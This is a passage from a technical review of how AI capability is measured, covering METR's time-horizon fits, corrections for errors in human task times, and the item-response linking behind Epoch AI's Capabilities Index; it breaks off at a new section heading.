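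Model 2 does the averaging that Moss asked for. Nguyen and Fithian define a success curve as the average over all tasks of a given length, computed by integrating over both the family and the task deviations, so their horizons are marginal. For the strongest AI models, the resulting curves nearly match those of the baseline, which has no spread in difficulty. On this evidence, METR's 80% horizons for recent AI models are already approximately marginal, and the claim that they are ten times too long is wrong.

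It remains unclear why Moss's marginal horizons are so short. The typical horizons are roughly 20 times as long. Kwa could not explain the short marginal horizons, and Moss attributed the gap to the spread in difficulty alone. But if one standard deviation of difficulty is equivalent to a factor of 4.7 in task length, the spread can account for a ratio of at most 3.7 between the typical and marginal 80% horizons. Its effect is greatest for an AI model that passes every task below some difficulty and fails every task above it. That AI model's typical 80% horizon equals its 50% horizon, and its marginal 80% horizon is the length at which a fifth of tasks are too hard. In a normal distribution, the hardest fifth starts 0.84 standard deviations above the average, so the ratio is 4.7 to the power 0.84, or 3.7. With a gentler curve, the ratio is smaller.

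One possible cause is that Moss gives each task its own slope. On a task with a slope of 0.2, an AI model succeeds only 69% of the time even when the task is 50 times shorter than the model's horizon. A modest number of such tasks would pull the average success rate below 80% at almost every length. Barry pointed out that an analyst who lets slopes vary by task has to carry that variation into the horizons. The typical horizons would omit most of that variation. This explanation is a guess, and an error in the calculation would also account for the gap.

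### Tasks with only estimated lengths

Barry had already built a Bayesian version of METR's fit, with marginal horizons, and its 80% horizons for recent leading AI models were about twice METR's. Barry estimated them from the original task suite, shortly after the release of Opus 4.5. Barry said that most of the differences were within the uncertainty, and that the choice of data probably raised these 80% horizons somewhat, since many of the 50% horizons were higher too.

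Barry attributed the disagreement with Moss to the 29% of tasks whose lengths are experts' estimates. If an expert estimates that a six-hour task takes two hours, AI models will fail it more often than other two-hour tasks, and it will look unusually hard for its length in a fit that uses the estimate. Moss used a single spread of difficulty for all tasks, so errors in the estimates inflated it. Barry handled tasks with estimated and measured times separately, and defined the horizon using only those with measured times.

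Using a single spread for all tasks distorts 80% horizons the most. Estimated lengths are most common among the longest tasks, but a leading AI model's 80% horizon depends on much shorter tasks, most of which have measured times. If poor estimates for ten-hour tasks inflate the spread, half-hour tasks look less predictable than they are.

Suppose the spread is 1 on the log-odds scale for the 71% of tasks with measured times and 3 for the rest. A single spread fitted to all tasks would be about 1.8, which would give the AI model in the worked example a marginal 80% horizon of 17 minutes, when the correct figure for measured tasks is 31 minutes. Fitting a single spread can therefore plausibly shorten horizons by a factor of two, but Barry's horizons and Moss's differ by something like a factor of 20.

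It explains the gap between Barry and METR rather better. Errors in the recorded task lengths and differences in difficulty both flatten METR's fitted curve. Kwa expected that correcting for the errors would raise METR's 80% horizons to the true marginal ones, and that also removing the differences in difficulty would raise them further, to the typical ones. Barry's doubling is in the direction Kwa predicted.

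Part of the remaining difference is a matter of definition. METR's figure applies to tasks that its records list as one hour long, some of which really take three. Barry's applies to tasks that a skilled human has been timed doing, which is closer to what most readers think a horizon means. But few of the longest tasks have a measured time, so there will be less and less data for Barry's version as 80% horizons lengthen.

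The size of the correction is also uncertain. At the time of the exchange, Barry was still preparing a version of the code that others could run. Korenblit later added errors in human times to Moss's statistical model, but reported no new 80% horizons. Moss expected any such correction based on METR's public data to depend heavily on the prior, because the data include only one recorded time per task, which gives little information about the error in that time.

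Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch adds a further difficulty that neither side of the February exchange considered. If an AI model's success rate is close to 80% at every task length from 2 to 30 minutes, two analyses can give success rates within a few percentage points of each other and still place the model's 80% horizon at opposite ends of that range. The predicted success rates at 5, 15 and 60 minutes would then be more informative than the horizon.

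## Accounting for error in human task times

METR's standard fit treats each task's recorded length as exact, whether it is a geometric mean of measured times or an expert's estimate. People's times vary widely, so a task with a recorded length of two hours may really take one hour or four. Even random errors of this kind bias the fitted horizons in predictable directions.

### What a recorded length measures

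The error in a task time is its deviation from a true length, which depends on who is doing the task. The professionals whom METR times have about five years of relevant experience on average. They also start without context, so a two-hour task takes two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project. The best engineers at AI companies would be faster. The type of average also matters, and METR says that arithmetic means would make the averaged times about 25% longer. Once the group of people and the type of average are chosen, the true length is the average that METR would get by timing very many such people.

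In the March review for METR, Barry measured how far the recorded lengths are from this ideal. Barry assumed that each person's time is the true length multiplied by a log-normal error. Using tasks with several successful attempts, Barry estimated that the logarithm of this error has a standard deviation of 0.78, which puts 80% of single attempts within about a factor of 3 of the true length. Averaging n attempts divides the standard deviation by √n, so four successes reduce it to 0.39.

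For the experts' estimates, Barry used tasks that had both successful human times and an estimate made beforehand. The standard deviation was 1.05, and 80% of the estimates were within about a factor of 4.

The estimates METR relies on may be worse than this. In the comments on *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Barry recalled hearing that only 60% of estimates were within a factor of 3, whereas a standard deviation of 1.05 implies 70%. Estimates can also be compared with actual times only for tasks that somebody finished. METR uses estimates for tasks that nobody attempted or completed, and experts may be worse at judging those.

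### How the errors change the curve

An AI model with a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.8 passes 75% of one-hour tasks. If a six-hour task is wrongly recorded as taking one hour, the AI model has only a 42% chance of passing it. If a ten-minute task is wrongly recorded as taking one hour, the chance is 93%. Both recorded times are wrong by a factor of six, but the first error lowers success by 33 percentage points, while the second raises it by only 18. Together, such errors make the AI model look less reliable on one-hour tasks than it is, which lowers its estimated 80% horizon.

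The effect is the same as that of differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length, and so is the approximate formula. If true lengths are spread evenly on a log scale and the errors have standard deviation σ, the fitted slope is about β / √(1 + πβ²σ²/8). For this AI model:

| Source of every task length | Error σ | Fitted slope | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact measurement | 0 | 0.80 | 42 min |
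| Four successful attempts | 0.39 | 0.79 | 41 min |
| One successful attempt | 0.78 | 0.75 | 37 min |
| Expert's estimate | 1.05 | 0.71 | 34 min |

The 50% horizon stays at four hours in this calculation because there are plenty of tasks on both sides of it, which is not the case near the long end of the suite. A recorded length of 24 hours is more likely to be too high than too low, because METR's suite has few tasks longer than that. Most of the longest recorded lengths are therefore probably too high, and an AI model that passes those tasks gets too much credit. When an AI model's 50% horizon is near the long end of the suite, the flatter slope also raises it, just as failures on very short tasks do.

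### Capping and simulation

Barry's simplest correction was to cap all task lengths at eight hours. Barry was fairly confident that several tasks take at least that long, so the cap was meant to be conservative. It lowered recent AI models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15% and had less effect on older AI models and on 80% horizons. Some 50% horizons stayed above eight hours, which Barry took as a sign that the long horizons were not caused by a few absurdly overestimated tasks. That is reasonable, but a horizon above eight hours is longer than every task in the capped suite, so it depends on extending the logistic curve past the data. The cap also doesn't correct errors below eight hours, such as a two-hour task recorded as taking six.

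The second correction, SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), starts by making the errors worse:

1. Multiply the task lengths by additional random errors whose variance is λ times the variance of the existing errors. With λ = 1, the total variance is twice the original.
2. Refit the success curve. Barry did this for 200 simulated datasets at each value of λ.
3. Fit a curve to the relationship between λ and the estimated horizon. Barry used h(λ) = h(0) × e^(bλ), where b measures how fast the horizon changes as errors increase.
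4. Extend that curve back to λ = −1, where the total error variance would be zero.

Barry left the 66 very short software tasks unchanged, because METR had timed people on them in a different way and they hardly affected the results. For Claude Opus 4.6, SIMEX gave the following horizons (the uncorrected figures are approximate):

| Fit | 50% horizon, uncorrected | 50% horizon, corrected | 80% horizon, uncorrected | 80% horizon, corrected |
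|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slope | 12 h | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Separate slope, predictions multiplied by 0.995 | 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 17 min | 1 h 25 min |
| Shared slope | 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 36 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Weibull curve | 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 8 min | 1 h 14 min |

The correction lowers the 50% horizon by 36% with a separate slope and by 6% with the shared slope. The two estimates differ by almost four hours before the correction and by 13 minutes after it. They are also close on the private tasks alone, at 5 hours 20 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes.

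The slopes implied by the ratios of the 50% to the 80% horizons help explain the agreement. The correction raises Opus 4.6's separately fitted slope from about 0.59 to 0.77 but leaves the shared slope at about 0.84. The shared slope is fitted to more than twenty AI models, most of which have many tasks on both sides of their horizons, so errors in the longest tasks barely affect it. With the slope nearly constant, errors in task length change the 50% horizon by only 6%, so most of the 36% reduction seems to come from the change in slope. Opus 4.6's unusually shallow slope may partly result from wrong task lengths, in which case pooling the slopes had already removed most of the error.

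The size of the correction is very uncertain. When Barry added as much error as the data already contain, the simulated 50% horizons ranged from no change to an increase of 150%. The average increase on the fitted curve is 57%, which gives a horizon of about 19 hours. Extending a straight line back through the same two points would give a corrected horizon of about 5 hours instead of the curve's 7 hours 38 minutes, and there are no data at λ = −1 to show which is right. Barry estimated overall that correcting the errors would lower the leading AI models' 50% horizons by around 30%, but could not rule out anything from 0 to 60%. Barry also estimated that it would raise 80% horizons by around 20%, with a range of 0 to 50%.

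For AI models before Claude Opus 4.5, the correction did not substantially change the 50% horizon. Thomas Kwa of METR likewise said in January 2026 that adding independent errors to the human times had minimal impact on the results. SIMEX failed for the 50% horizon from local regression, because the curve sometimes never crossed 50% with the extra errors.

### True lengths as unknowns

A Bayesian fit can correct for the errors without extrapolating. It treats the true length Tᵢ of each task as one more unknown, alongside the horizons and slopes:

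ln Tᵢ ~ Normal(m, ω²)

ln yᵢₖ ~ Normal(ln Tᵢ, σ²)

ln eᵢ ~ Normal(ln Tᵢ, σₑ²)

log-odds of success = β (ln h − ln Tᵢ)

The first line is the prior for true lengths, with centre m and spread ω. The second describes the time yᵢₖ of the k-th person who finished task i, and the third describes an expert's estimate eᵢ. The last line is METR's success curve with the true length in place of the recorded one. Fitting all four together carries uncertainty in the task lengths into the horizons.

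Before the AI results come in, the first three lines pull each recorded length towards the centre of the suite, using the same shrinkage formula as for slopes. Suppose that true lengths centre on one hour with ω = 2, which gives a 95% range from about 1 minute to 50 hours. For a task with a recorded length of 24 hours:

| Source of the 24 hours | Posterior median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's estimate | 12 h | 2 to 75 h |
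| One successful attempt | 16 h | 4 to 65 h |
| Four successful attempts | 21 h | 10 to 45 h |

If the prior is right, an expert's estimate of 24 hours is therefore better evidence that a task takes 12 hours than that it takes 24. Most of METR's longest tasks have no measured time, so they belong in the top row.

The AI results then change these lengths further. If AI models keep failing a task with a recorded length of one hour, the fit raises its estimate of how long the task takes people. This is risky, because the task may take people exactly an hour and just be hard for AI models. With only the four lines above, the fit would attribute all unexpected results to error in the human time, and "length" would gradually come to mean difficulty for AI models.

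The remedy is to also give each task its own deviation in difficulty, as Moss did. When a task's AI results don't match its recorded length, the fit then splits the mismatch between error in the length and unusual difficulty, in proportion to their variances. Moss treated the recorded lengths as exact and found a spread in difficulty equivalent to a factor of 4.7 in task length. With Barry's error sizes, and only one successful attempt behind each measured length, errors in length would account for about 31% of that variance and leave a spread equivalent to a factor of 3.6. Suppose the AI results make a task look as hard as an average task five times its recorded length. The fit would nearly double the length if it is an expert's estimate, but if it comes from four successful attempts, the fit would raise it by only 15% and treat the task as unusually hard.

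Separating the two variances requires outside information about the size of the errors. With only one recorded time per task, the AI results determine only the sum of the variances, and the split depends on the prior. Moss, who did not have the individual times, warned that the credible intervals were too narrow because the fit did not account for these errors.

Korenblit later found that METR's public repository also contains individual human attempts. Several times for one task show directly how much people differ. As a personal project, Korenblit added the missing layer and compared three distributions for the timing errors by how well they predicted times left out of the fit:

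| Distribution of human times | Predictive score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Student-t on the log scale | −1097.5 |
| Log-normal | −1164.9 |
| Weibull | −1219.3 |

The Student-t distribution is bell-shaped like the normal but has heavier tails, so it allows for occasional very large errors. Excess kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that is zero for a normal distribution, was 8.2 for the logged times. The logged times were also skewed towards long times, and the Weibull did worst because its logarithm is always skewed towards short times.

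The choice of distribution can noticeably change the estimated length of a single task. Suppose three people finish a task in 1 hour, 1.2 hours and 12 hours. The log-normal gives a length of 2.4 hours, the geometric mean. A Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.5 gives 1.3 hours because it mostly discounts the slowest person. Barry had found that the log-normal fitted reasonably well, which partly conflicts with Korenblit's analysis. If Korenblit is right, most recorded lengths are more accurate than a standard deviation of 0.78 suggests, and a few are much less accurate.

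### Failed human attempts

METR's geometric mean of human task times leaves out everyone who failed. On a hard task, the people who succeed are likely to be faster than average, which makes the recorded task length too short.

Survival analysis, developed for data in which some patients are still alive when a study ends, can include failed attempts. A success after y hours contributes the probability density of finishing at y, and a failure after x hours contributes the probability of needing more than x. If two people finish a task in 2 and 3 hours and a third gives up after 6, METR's method gives a task length of 2.4 hours. With a log-normal error of 0.78, the maximum-likelihood estimate including the failure is 3.9 hours.

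METR excluded failed attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. If someone does all the work in two hours and then loses the result to a formatting mistake, the failure doesn't show that the task takes more than two hours. Treating every failure as a lower bound on task time would therefore make some tasks look too long, so the best estimate is probably somewhere between the results of excluding failures and treating them all as lower bounds.

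In the reanalysis that ErnestScribbler posted on LessWrong on 29 November 2026, taking failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28 to 47%. For recent AI models, this increase is about as large as the reduction from Barry's proposed noise correction to the 50% horizon.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses human success rates as the baseline for AI models. It fits a success curve to people as well as to AI models, and defines the horizon as the task length at which the two curves cross. Below that length, the AI model is more reliable than METR's human testers. By this definition, horizons double every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizons over the same period.

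Much of that difference could come from the slopes of the two curves. If the AI curve has slope β and the human curve has a shallower slope b, increasing ln h by 1 moves the crossing point by β / (β − b) on the log scale. If both slopes were constant and b were 72% of β, the crossing point would move 3.6 times as fast as the 50% horizon, enough to explain the whole difference between 6.8 and 1.9 months. The closer the two curves are to parallel, the more a small error in either slope moves the crossing point. Human failures for irrelevant reasons also make the human curve too low, which makes the task length at the crossing point too long.

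### Errors that tasks share

Random errors partly cancel across 228 tasks, but an error that affects all of them does not. If every recorded length is twice the true one, every horizon doubles. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changes horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Barry's figure of 0.78 is consistent with this, since it corresponds to a factor of 2.2.

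Random uncertainty in the human times had a much smaller effect, widening the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%. If this uncertainty is independent of the uncertainty already in the intervals, their squares add, so the human times contribute a little over half as much error as everything else combined. The widening covers only random error, so the intervals can still be too narrow if the human times are all too long or all too short.

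Doubling times were much more stable, moving by less than 10% in every variation of ErnestScribbler's analysis. The reason is easiest to see if the recorded length is c × Tᵏ, where T is the true length. Recorded horizons then follow

ln(recorded horizon) = ln c + k ln(true horizon).

The constant c shifts the whole trend up or down, and only k affects the growth rate. The value of k differs from 1 only if the error grows or shrinks with task length.

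METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which would be a bias of this kind. If so, these people's fast times would make long tasks look too short, so k would be below 1 and true horizons would be doubling faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the necessary data.

The bias would have to be large to change the doubling time much over the whole chart because, as METR points out, its task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. If the recorded lengths fell increasingly short as tasks got longer, reaching half the true length for the longest tasks, k would be 0.92 and a measured doubling time of 7 months would really be 6.5 months. If they reached a quarter of the true length, it would be 5.9 months.

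Estimates of recent progress are more sensitive to errors in human task times because they depend on a narrower range of tasks. Tom Cunningham of METR noted that a systematic error in the estimated lengths of long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. For example, if recorded horizons rise from 1 hour to 8 hours in a year, they appear to double every four months. But if the estimates for tasks of around 8 hours are double the true length and those for one-hour tasks are correct, horizons actually rise from 1 hour to 4 hours, doubling every six months.

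## Placing many benchmarks on one capability scale

METR chooses its own tasks and can give all of them to every AI model. Published benchmark results have many more gaps, because developers mostly report the benchmarks that are current when an AI model comes out, and few people pay to test old AI models on new benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) collected scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, but has only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, or 19%.

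Filling the gaps would have limited benefit, because a benchmark can't distinguish between models that all score near 0% or near 100%. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Similarly, o1 and o3 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. No single benchmark covers the whole range of capability, so Ho and colleagues combined many benchmarks, each covering a short range, into one scale. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI updates as new results come in.

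### Linking AI models that share no benchmark

The statistical model is two-parameter item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question:

expected score of AI model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)).

C is the AI model's ability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. The slope reflects how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, scores go from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of ability, and α is large. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions has a small α.

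A model with a given ability can therefore score very differently on different benchmarks. In data that Epoch AI publishes with the index, one version of GPT-5 mini has an ECI of 142. It scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME, a high-school mathematics contest, and 19% on FrontierMath.

Suppose we have tested AI model A only on benchmark X, model B only on benchmark Y, and model L on both. All slopes are 1, and we set the difficulty of X to zero. The scores in brackets are predictions.

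| AI model | Score on X | Score on Y | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | (5%) | 0 |
| L | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| B | (95%) | 50% | 3 |

A scored 50% on X, so its ability equals X's difficulty, which is 0. L's 88% on X corresponds to log-odds of 2, so L has an ability of 2. On Y, L's log-odds are only −1, so Y has a difficulty of 3. B scored 50% on Y, so B has an ability of 3. A and B are now on the same scale, so we can compare them and predict how each would do on the benchmark it never took.

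One linking AI model is enough only because we assumed the slopes. Suppose that a fourth AI model scores 95% on X and 73% on Y. Its score on X puts it 1 unit above L in ability, but its log-odds on Y are 2 higher than L's, so the slope of Y is 2. The estimates of Y's difficulty and B's ability then both drop to 2.5.

Links also pass on errors. With 100 questions per benchmark, chance variation in the questions alone gives the estimated gap of 3 between A and B a 95% interval of about 2.1 to 3.9. An unrepresentative linking AI model can cause a larger error. If L's developer had trained it on problems like those in Y, and L had scored 50% there instead of 27%, Y would look easier and B's estimated ability would fall from 3 to 2, even though B's own results hadn't changed. With many links, such errors partly cancel. This is one reason Ho and colleagues dropped AI models with three or fewer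 scores, and Epoch AI likewise requires at least four for inclusion in the index.

The fit also does not account for why a score is missing, which matters if developers publish only their better results. Suppose an AI model's log-odds of success on individual benchmarks vary around its general level with a standard deviation of 0.5. If its developer runs eight benchmarks and publishes the best four, the model's estimated ability rises by about 0.36 log-odds on average, equivalent to improving from 50% to 59% on every benchmark. Epoch AI acknowledges the problem and adds scores from its own evaluations and from independent leaderboards, which report results whether or not they favor the developer.

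### Fixing the zero and the unit

As in any item response model, adding the same constant to all abilities and difficulties leaves every predicted score unchanged. With slopes in the formula, so does doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes. Data therefore cannot determine the scale's zero or unit, and the analyst has to fix two numbers by convention.

Ho and colleagues fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Readers who know both models can use the gap between them as a unit. For example, o1-mini, at 2.16, is about half that gap above GPT-4.

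Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Because the scale's zero is arbitrary, an ECI of 150 is not "15% better" than 130, just as 15 °C is not 50% hotter than 10 °C. The choice of fixed points also affects the error in other scores. If the estimated gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 were 5% too small, an AI model listed at 170 should be at about 168, even if the fit had measured its distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet perfectly.

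### From least squares to a posterior

The original fit minimises the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on the squares of the parameters, which are the abilities, difficulties and slopes. Like METR's accidental penalty, this one acts as a normal prior centred on zero. The fit takes a few seconds but does not produce a posterior.

Ho and colleagues calculated error bars by moving one AI model's ability away from its best-fit value until the total error of the fit rose by 5%. The result is a rough measure of how tightly the scores constrain that ability, but it doesn't correspond to a particular probability. It also depends on irrelevant data. If new results for other AI models doubled the total error, the 5% threshold would double too. Because the increase in error near the best fit is proportional to the square of the distance moved, this model's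 error bar would then grow by a factor of about 1.4, even though the evidence for its ability had not changed.

In November 2026 Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian fit developed by Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry. Barry says that besides giving better uncertainty estimates, the change allows direct comparisons between AI models. A joint posterior contains thousands of plausible sets of abilities, and the probability that one AI model is more capable than another is the share of those sets in which it ranks higher. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. A leaderboard would list Astra above both without showing the 28% chance that its place above Opus 5.5 is wrong.

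Bogaart and colleagues report that scores changed by about 1 ECI point on average for AI models stronger than the original GPT-4, with no notable change for any leading AI model. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so 1 point corresponds to a horizon about 15% longer. METR's choice of curve changes Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by far more. Claude Fable 5.2 holds the current record at 174, followed by Astra at 169, and a typical change of 1 point would not have closed that gap.

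All of these probabilities assume that the statistical model is right. The 72% accounts for Astra having too few scores, or lucky ones, but not for the possibility that Astra is better at some things and Opus 5.5 at others, in which case which one is more capable depends on the task.

### Benchmarks that are too hard or too easy

Bayesian fits help most near the bottom and top of the score range, where benchmarks provide little information. Results there also depend most on the details of the fit.

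New benchmarks are often too hard for all current AI models. Suppose two AI models with abilities of 2 and 2.5 score 2% and 5% on a new benchmark. The formula gives the benchmark a slope of 1.9 and a difficulty of 4.05. If the better AI model had scored 4%, the difficulty would be 4.7, and at 6% it would be 3.7. Changing one score by a percentage point in either direction therefore moves the difficulty over a range as wide as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues think their own estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high for this reason. Partial pooling would pull the benchmark's slope towards those of the others, and the difficulty estimate would become more stable as stronger AI models reached the middle of the benchmark's range.

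Old benchmarks cause trouble at the top. The new index turned out to depend on a seemingly minor choice about perfect scores, as Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, pointed out. Clipping means replacing 100% with something slightly lower. An analyst has to do this if the likelihood works with log-odds, since the log-odds of 100% are infinite, and the replacement can matter a good deal:

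| Recorded instead of 100% | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| 99% | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 |

If an AI model is scored on ten equally weighted benchmarks, raising the clipping limit on one of them from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.23 to its average log-odds, about as much as improving from 50% to 56% on all ten. The same change would barely affect squared error on the raw scores, because it is less than one percentage point. The switch from least squares could therefore have introduced this sensitivity, if the new likelihood gives more weight to small differences near 100%.

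Modeling the number of questions answered correctly would avoid clipping scores. If an AI model answers all 30 questions of a benchmark correctly, the likelihood is p³⁰, where p is its chance of answering each question correctly. The likelihood is 4% at p = 90%, 74% at p = 99% and 97% at p = 99.9%. A perfect score therefore sets only a lower limit on ability, just as passing every task sets only a lower limit on a horizon. But the analyst needs the number of questions behind every score, and has to allow for questions that resemble each other or have wrong answer keys.

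### Converting ability into human time

An ability of 2.65 or an ECI of 150 is hard to picture, so several groups have tried to express such scores in human working time. Ho and colleagues took the AI models that also had METR horizons, fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of them, and tested it on the rest. The line is

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 C − 4.58),

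with an R² of 0.85. For GPT-5 it gives about 3 hours, which is between METR's own estimates from its two suites. A doubling of the horizon takes 0.19 units of ability. That comes to between 4.5 and 5.5 ECI points, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet one puts at 130, and so agrees with Epoch AI's rule of thumb.

The combined score predicted horizons better than most single benchmarks did. Among the 18 benchmarks that shared enough AI models with METR, the median R² was 0.62, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, reached 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten AI models. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning it predicted horizons worse than guessing their average, even though it consists of programming tasks, like much of METR's suite.

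*BRIDGE* makes the conversion at the level of tasks. It combines METR's original 170 tasks with SWE-bench Verified, the machine learning competitions of MLE-bench, the cybersecurity challenges of Cybench, and GDPval, a set of office tasks from 44 occupations. The method has four steps:

1. Fit one ability per AI model, and a difficulty and slope per task, to all five benchmarks together. Only 51% of the table has entries, so the fit relies on linking.
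2. Using METR's tasks alone, fit a straight line between the estimated difficulty and the logarithm of the human time. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by 2.26.
3. Apply that line to the tasks without human times. A task 3 units harder than a one-hour task should take a person about 11.5 hours.
4. Convert abilities in the same way. An AI model's 50% horizon is the human time for a task whose difficulty equals its ability.

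*BRIDGE* takes the best AI model in each two-month period and finds that horizons double about every six months. The paper overstates this result by calling it independent validation of METR's trend, since the human times and part of the AI performance data come from METR. The result does show that adding four other benchmarks to METR's tasks leaves the trend roughly unchanged.

The method could save a lot of money, since nobody would have to pay professionals to work through each new benchmark. But predictions for single tasks are rough. Given the scatter of METR's human times around the fitted line, a prediction of one hour has a 95% range of about 3 minutes to 18 hours. If difficulty is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, as Nguyen and Fithian found, predictions in that range are even rougher. Averaging over a hundred tasks removes most of the random error, but not error shared by a whole benchmark.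 If a benchmark tests something that is easy for people but hard for AI models, such as reading a cluttered diagram, *BRIDGE* will overestimate how long its tasks take people.

SWE-bench Verified offers a check because its creators sorted the tasks into four broad bands of human completion time, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. *BRIDGE* reports good agreement with these bands and with the fastest human solution times on Cybench. MLE-bench suits the statistical model less well. *BRIDGE* turns each of 38 competitions into three tasks: submitting a valid entry, beating the median entry, and winning a medal. An AI model that wins a medal has necessarily passed the other two, but the statistical model treats the three results as separate evidence of ability, so it overstates how much evidence the competitions provide.

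In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues report an index called the MCI alongside time horizons and conclude that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Adding much longer tasks to a suite also creates a linking problem. The time people take to complete each task puts the old and new tasks on one scale, but the new tasks take so long that many of these times have to be estimated. AI models that attempted both sets provide the other link, as L did above, but the strongest of them pass nearly all of the old tasks.

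### One ability or several

Ho and colleagues summarize an AI model's capabilities with a single number because that was the simplest thing to try, though they do not believe one number captures those capabilities. They checked how well this works by comparing fitted with actual scores. Benchmarks that had over 25 scores gave an average R² of 0.71, and the average rose to 0.81 when they kept only those with over 40.

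These figures are less reassuring than they look because they measure how well the formula reproduces scores it was fitted to. The data also run from GPT-4's predecessors to GPT-5, and over that range almost any measure of general progress, even release date, would account for much of the variation. Choosing between current AI models is harder, since the top ten in the paper are within about 0.2 units of each other, and a model's strength in one area can easily outweigh such a small difference in general ability.

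The errors also differ by developer, which random noise would not explain. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude models score better than their general ability predicts, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scores worse. On GeoBench, which requires working with images, several Claude models score worse than predicted and Gemini models score better. Ho and colleagues call this pattern weak evidence that Anthropic has concentrated more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

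When the table of scores has gaps, such specialisation makes an AI model's estimated overall ability depend on which benchmarks it was tested on. For example, one AI model might have an ability of 3 in coding and 2 in vision, and another the reverse. If both are tested on seven coding benchmarks and three vision benchmarks, equally weighted, their estimated overall abilities are about 2.7 and 2.3. With three coding and seven vision benchmarks, the order reverses. If each is tested only on the benchmarks it is good at, both get a 3.

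Epoch AI partly addresses this with separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. An AI model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on the mathematics benchmarks as a typical AI model with a general score of 160. Epoch AI rescales each index to match the general one, so the indices can show whether an AI model is strong in mathematics compared with other AI models, but not whether AI models as a group are better at mathematics than at programming.

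Some statistical models go much further. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, estimate eight abilities for each of six AI systems, among them language, social cognition and action planning. They use 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rated how much each question demands of each ability, on a scale from 0 to 5. For every ability that a question requires, the statistical model computes a margin m, the AI system's ability minus the demand, and combines the margins into log-odds of success:

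log-odds = a − (1/τ) ln(average of e^(−τm)).

Here a is a constant, and τ controls how far one ability can make up for another. When τ is close to zero, the formula averages the margins, and as τ grows, it approaches the smallest margin. Suppose a is zero and a question requires two abilities, with margins of 3 and −1. The chance of success is 73% when τ is close to zero, 42% when τ is 1, and 27% when τ is very large. A single-ability index cannot represent how a weakness in one ability limits success in this way.

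Prunty and colleagues found that the AI systems differed more across the eight dimensions than across model families. This is not strong evidence against a single ability, because if all six systems had strong language and weak planning to the same degree, one ability per system would still describe them well, with planning questions counting as harder. A single scale fails when one system is ahead in language and another in planning. Prunty and colleagues also point out that the rating scales are not comparable between abilities, since a demand of 4 on working memory need not be as hard as a 4 on social reasoning.

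Separating the abilities takes a lot of data. Prunty and colleagues started with 18 abilities, dropped two on which the two raters didn't agree, and merged the remaining 16 into eight because hard questions tend to demand many abilities at once. Even then, 97% of the questions require language only at levels 1 and 2. If an AI system answers nearly all of these correctly, they show that its language ability is above that level, but the estimate of how far above depends on the prior. They also fit each AI system separately, with fixed weights for the abilities, and leave a hierarchical version covering many systems to future work.

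Epoch AI's data are too sparse to estimate eight separate abilities for each of 179 AI models. That would require 1,432 unknowns, more than the 1,324 scores that Ho and colleagues had. Partial pooling is a compromise that gives each AI model a general ability plus a deviation for each subject, and shrinks the deviations towards zero unless there is good evidence for them. An AI model with four scores would stay close to its general ability in every subject, while one with thirty could show a clear weakness in vision. The intervals for general ability would widen, because a few coding scores would no longer count as direct evidence about other subjects.

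Even then, the index could only cover abilities that somebody has measured. In its November update, METR tries to widen the range of measured abilities with tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked AI models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. AI models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI models much more easily on tasks with automatically checkable answers than on tasks like these, so a general index made mostly from checkable benchmarks probably overstates how general the progress is.

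### Whether equal steps are equal gains

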